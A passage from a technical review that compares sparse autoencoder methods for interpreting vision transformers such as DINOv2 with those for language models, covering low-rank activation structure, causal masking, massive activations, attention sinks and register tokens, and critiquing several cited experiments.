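| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

With the same number of active latents, Spatial SAE always matches the labelled concepts better than an ordinary SAE but reconstructs much worse. At equal reconstruction, the advantage mostly disappears. An ordinary SAE with 16 active latents explains about as much variance as a Spatial SAE with 256, and their concept scores are almost equal. Still, the ordinary SAE never reaches a concept score of 65 in the table, so worse reconstruction alone does not explain Spatial SAE's gain. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages Spatial SAE when many latents are active, because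 Mencattini and colleagues tuned its settings at 16.

The lost variance is mostly fine detail. The ordinary SAE's lead in explained variance grows from 0.11 for the slowest changes across the grid to 0.37 for the fastest. Mencattini and colleagues describe these fast changes as a range that contains no concepts, and note that ordinary SAE codes contain more than four times as much fast variation as the labelled regions do. But the labels mark objects and surfaces, which are large and continuous. A latent for a texture boundary or a sharp corner could be interpretable and still receive no credit in this comparison.

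Region coherence is a fairer test of layout. It compares the codes of patches in the same labelled region with those of patches in different regions, using only pairs that are the same distance apart. The story tests of TFA lacked this control. With TopK, the region coherence score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The gains also persisted when Mencattini and colleagues retrained the method with the same settings on COCO-Stuff, another labelled collection.

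Most of the improvement comes from the penalty rather than from using neighbouring patches. In a version whose smooth code depends only on the patch's own activation, adding the penalty raised the concept score by 6.5 points. Replacing that version's encoder with attention over the neighbours added another 2. Earlier tokens added similarly little to SAE reconstructions of text, probably because each activation already contains much of the context in both kinds of network.

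### The rank of a smooth field

A smooth field made of *m* patterns has rank at most *m*, just as *r* latents that stay on through a text contribute a matrix of rank at most *r*. Each pattern has a map, which gives its strength on each patch, and a direction in activation space, so its contribution has rank 1. For example, let sky fade along a strip of four patches with strengths 3, 2, 1, 0 and direction (1, 0, 1), while grass grows with strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and direction (0, 1, 1). The sum is

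$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3&0&3\\2&1&3\\1&2&3\\0&3&3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has four different rows but only rank 2.

This argument bounds the rank by the number of patterns in the image, whether or not they are smooth. In the experiments above, each synthetic image contained nine smooth concepts and four local ones, so the local part had a rank of at most 4, lower than that of the smooth part. Smoothness gives a separate bound. If every map is a combination of the nine slowest wave patterns on the grid (three in each direction), the rank is at most 9, even if a hundred concepts contribute.

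As with the document vectors of many texts, neither bound extends to a collection of images, because different images contain different concepts. Mencattini and colleagues do not report the rank of the smooth fields they learned. Measuring the effective rank of $SD$ for single images and for the whole collection would show whether real images behave this way.

Some evidence for low rank within images comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors for a language model. In *LRCP*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the visual tokens in two LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In every layer, far fewer components than dimensions were needed to explain 90% or 95% of the variance. Early layers needed fewer components than late ones.

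Part of this gap would exist for any activations, because LLaVA-v1.5-7B represents an image with 576 tokens and its language model has 4,096 dimensions. The matrix for a single image therefore has a rank of at most 576. A better baseline would be the rank of a matrix of 576 tokens drawn from different images.

In the second measurement, Lu and colleagues removed 80% of the visual tokens at random and estimated the leading directions again. In most layers, the new directions had a similarity above 0.9 to the original ones. This is stronger evidence than the first measurement, because if a few extreme tokens had created those directions, removing most of the tokens would usually have destroyed them.

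LRCP uses this structure to shorten the input. It computes the top four or eight components and scores each token by the squared length of the part that lies outside them. It keeps the tokens with high scores and merges each of the others into the most similar kept token. With an average of 64 visual tokens per layer instead of 576, LLaVA-v1.5-7B kept 94.7% of its performance. Keeping the tokens closest to the shared subspace instead lowered accuracy on the GQA question set from 57.1% to 54.7%, compared with 61.9% for the full model. Departures from the shared subspace therefore matter modestly more than the subspace itself.

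The remainder in LRCP is what is left after PCA, and nobody has shown that it has a sparse code. Like Outlier Pursuit, LRCP treats whole tokens as exceptions. It supports the low-rank part of the classical model for image tokens but provides no evidence about the sparse part.

### Neighbours on every side and a past only

A patch in DINOv2 can draw on the whole image, and its smooth code comes from neighbours in every direction. In a language model such as Llama, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so anything an activation shares with its context must come from earlier tokens.

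This alone makes the shared part smaller. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.7. The best linear prediction from the past explains 49% of the signal's variance, while the best linear prediction from both sides explains 66%. Image patches also have neighbours above and below, which should increase the difference. Even if patches and tokens depended on their neighbours equally strongly, a method like Spatial SAE would extract a larger shared part from images than from text.

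Averages over conversation turns also use text on both sides of a token, but they include information that was not yet available to the model at that token. The difference is also between models rather than between images and text, since BERT attends in both directions. Training a spatial-style SAE on BERT would show how much of the contrast comes from the causal mask.

### A fixed grid and texts of any length

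Every image in the DINOv2 experiments has the same 256 positions, so one neighbour graph works for all the images, and each position's average is taken over the whole collection. Kim, Kim and colleagues found, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, that the SAE latents that detect position together cover the entire grid. In early layers these latents respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and in later layers to more diffuse areas.

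Texts have no such common frame. Only long texts have a 3,000th token, and that token plays no fixed role, whereas the top row of a photograph often shows sky or ceiling. This is the weakest of the differences, because position is also easy to describe in language models, where the position part of the activations has a rank of about ten over 512 tokens. The fixed grid is also a feature of the experiment rather than of images. Qwen2.5-VL produces a variable number of tokens per image, and Lu and colleagues had to fix that number to compare it with other models.

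### Distance as a guide to what belongs together

Two adjacent patches in an image usually show the same surface, but related words in a text can be far apart. In the sentence "The keys that she had left in the drawer were rusty", the verb "were" belongs with "keys", eight words earlier, not with the adjacent "drawer". A pronoun can refer to a person introduced several paragraphs before. A penalty that pulls neighbouring codes together would blur such distinctions between neighbouring words.

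No study appears to have directly compared such links in patches with those in tokens, but indirect evidence supports the difference. Kim and colleagues explained image classifications using latents whose activations they had averaged over all patches, which discards information about which patch influenced which. Their explanations still accounted for 94% of the behaviour of a supervised vision transformer and 85% of DINOv2's. Averaging over tokens seems unlikely to work this well for text, where induction heads depend on finding one particular earlier token. However, classification requires only one label per image, so layout matters little in the task Kim and colleagues chose. Counting objects or describing their relations would be a harder test.

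Images also have long-range links, such as the one between the two visible halves of a dog behind a tree. Spatial SAE misses these because it reads only the 12 nearest patches. The mathematics does not require neighbours to be nearby, and Mencattini and colleagues allow the neighbour graph to use attention weights or similarity instead of distance, so one could connect "were" to "keys". But a graph built from a model's own activations makes some smoothness inevitable, because it connects tokens that are already similar.

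### Backgrounds and changing contexts

DINOv2 receives all patches of an image at once and can use the whole background in every layer, whereas the context in a text accumulates token by token. The growth of intrinsic dimension with position in a text therefore has no counterpart in an image. Context in a text can also abruptly lose relevance when the topic changes, and a slow latent then stays active for several tokens too long.

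The stability result in LRCP is not good evidence for this contrast because it relies on random removal. A random fifth of a text's tokens would also include every topic in the text, while the first fifth would not. A better test would be to estimate the leading directions from the first part of a text and from the top rows of an image, then check how well each set describes the rest. Images may do worse than expected, since the top rows of a landscape can contain only sky.

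Images and text both have boundaries. An image is rarely one smooth background, and the squared penalty in Spatial SAE increases wherever two regions meet. The static scene in a surveillance video is a special case even among images.

### A new word at every step

The most basic difference is that images are continuous and text is discrete, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying vision models. The first vector of a patch depends on its pixels, so two patches of blue sky start out nearly identical. The tokens "the" and "volcano" start from different rows of the embedding table even when they are adjacent, and the model has to add whatever they share.

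The changing part should therefore be larger in text. In TFA, the novel component explained about four times as much of the variance on web text as the predictable one. For images, the best allocation in Spatial SAE gave 14 of 16 active latents to the smooth field with TopK and 10 to 14 with the other sparsity rules. These results are consistent with this expectation, but one measures explained variance and the other counts latents. Mencattini and colleagues also chose the allocation mainly by its match to labelled regions, which favours smooth latents. A direct comparison would apply one measure to both, such as the variance that the 12 nearest positions explain beyond what 12 random positions from the same image or text explain.

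Each patch can still be complex even when patches have a large part in common. Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, need more than 500 active latents per patch, while SAEs for GPT-2 Small need 12 to 74 per token at a comparable explained variance. They suggest that patches and tokens are units of different sizes. CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, so the totals are about 25,000 active latents for an image and 12,000 to 76,000 for a full text. The counts also vary widely between vision models. Mencattini and colleagues explained 70% of DINOv2's variance with only 16 latents per patch.

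### Massive activations and the top singular value

Outliers called massive activations can make a text's activation matrix look low-rank for reasons unrelated to any background. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds enormous values to a few coordinates of a few tokens, especially the first. These values persist in the residual stream until layer 31, where another MLP cancels them by adding their negatives.

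For such a coordinate, the MLP's output is approximately proportional to the square of the input's component along one direction. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction, so an input aligned with it makes them all large at once, in almost fixed proportions. If several tokens have massive activations in the same proportions, their rows are nearly multiples of one another, and together they add only about one dimension to the rank.

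Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove what one such row does to the singular values. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's activation and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of *R* that lies along the first token's direction. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

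The inequality holds because the top squared singular value is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction, and the right-hand side is that sum for the first token's direction.

For example, a sequence could have a first token of length 100 followed by 500 tokens of length 1, all mutually perpendicular. Here *M* is 10,000, *R* is 500 and α is 0, so the first token's direction holds 95% of the squared length. Adding that token lowers the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values from 500 to 1.6, but it lowers Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which uses the singular values themselves, only to about 278. A claim that middle layers are nearly rank 1 thus depends heavily on both the outlier and the formula.

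Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The normalised entropy of the squared singular values then stayed around 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The apparent compression of the middle layers came mostly from one row of the matrix, so it is not evidence of a background that all tokens share.

These outliers remain low-rank over a corpus. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after the layer where massive activations begin, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction whatever the input. The first-token rows from different texts would therefore be nearly parallel. This is unsurprising when every input begins with the same special token, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language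 Models* (2026) also lists punctuation and light words such as "the" and "of" among the tokens that attract such attention.

Attention sinks are a related phenomenon that researchers often treat as the same one. A sink is a token that carries little information but receives most of the attention from many heads. A head with nothing to contribute can attend to the sink and change little. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites the related argument that sinks limit how much tokens mix in deep models.

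In the Llama 3 experiment, removing the massive activation also removed the sinks, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this connection results from how most models are built. They suppressed massive activations while keeping the sinks by changing the normalisation, and they could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate on attention also reduced massive activations, lowering the largest coordinate in Pythia-410M from 17,536 to 378. Only massive activations directly affect the rank of the activation matrix, because sinks concentrate the attention weights, which form a different matrix.

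### High-norm patches and registers

Large vision transformers also have outliers. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Darcet and colleagues, who found that about 2% of DINOv2's patches have unusually large norms. These patches tend to lie in uninformative background areas, and the model may use them to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are extra input tokens that correspond to no part of the image, the outliers largely disappeared from the patches and the patch activations became smoother.

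Text and vision models both put extreme values where local content matters least. A text model can always use the first token for this, but a vision model without registers may have to use patches that would otherwise describe the image.

Their effect on the singular values could differ. About 2% of a 256-patch grid is six patches, and their positions vary between images. Suppose these six are ten times as long as the other 250, whose directions are spread out. The share of the total squared length in any one of the six patches' directions is then about 71% if they all point the same way, but only 12% if they are perpendicular to one another. The bound above applies to any row, but it is the same in both cases, and no published measurement seems to show which case is closer to the truth.

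Varma and colleagues tried to compare the functions of registers and high-norm patches. They trained SAEs on each kind of token at layer 8 of the smallest DINOv2 models, set the five most active latents to zero, and measured how much later patch activations changed. Similarity to the original activations dropped by 48% for registers and by 0.3% for high-norm patches. They conclude that register latents are about 150 times more important.

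The control experiments make this doubtful. Zeroing the five least active register latents caused a drop of 47%, so the choice of latents hardly mattered. The SAEs for registers and outliers also reconstructed activations poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, and inserting these reconstructions could itself do damage. Replacing one register with its average had almost no effect, while replacing two produced most of the damage.

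Another weakness of the result for high-norm patches is that Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm, which yields patches whether or not any are true outliers. They note that earlier work saw the outliers emerge in the largest DINOv2 models, so the patches selected in the smallest one may be ordinary.

Registers also affect how to interpret the Spatial SAE results. Mencattini and colleagues used a DINOv2 model with four registers and discarded the register activations before training, so their patches were largely free of outliers. Many text experiments keep the first token, which can dominate the variance. Some of the apparent order of image activations may come from this difference in preparation, so a comparison with text should at least drop the first few tokens.

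### What carries over to text

Despite these differences, neighbouring codes depend on each other in both image and text models, and the usual SAE objective ignores this dependence. Splitting the code into a shared part and a local part helps in both. Spatial SAE finds latents that cover whole regions, and Temporal SAEs find latents that follow the subject of a passage.

The split seems to matter more than the smoothing. As a control, Mencattini and colleagues applied the smooth penalty to an undivided code. At the penalty strength they eventually chose, the divided code scored 6.1 points higher on labelled concepts and did better in all 14 comparisons. Smoothing the whole code leaves no part of it free to represent details that change from one patch to the next. Text should need such a part even more, because so much changes with each word.

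The penalty itself transfers less well to text. On a chain of tokens, the smooth term of Spatial SAE becomes the squared difference between successive codes, which worked less well for Bhalla and colleagues than their contrastive loss. Their experiment does not show whether the squared penalty works better on text than no penalty.
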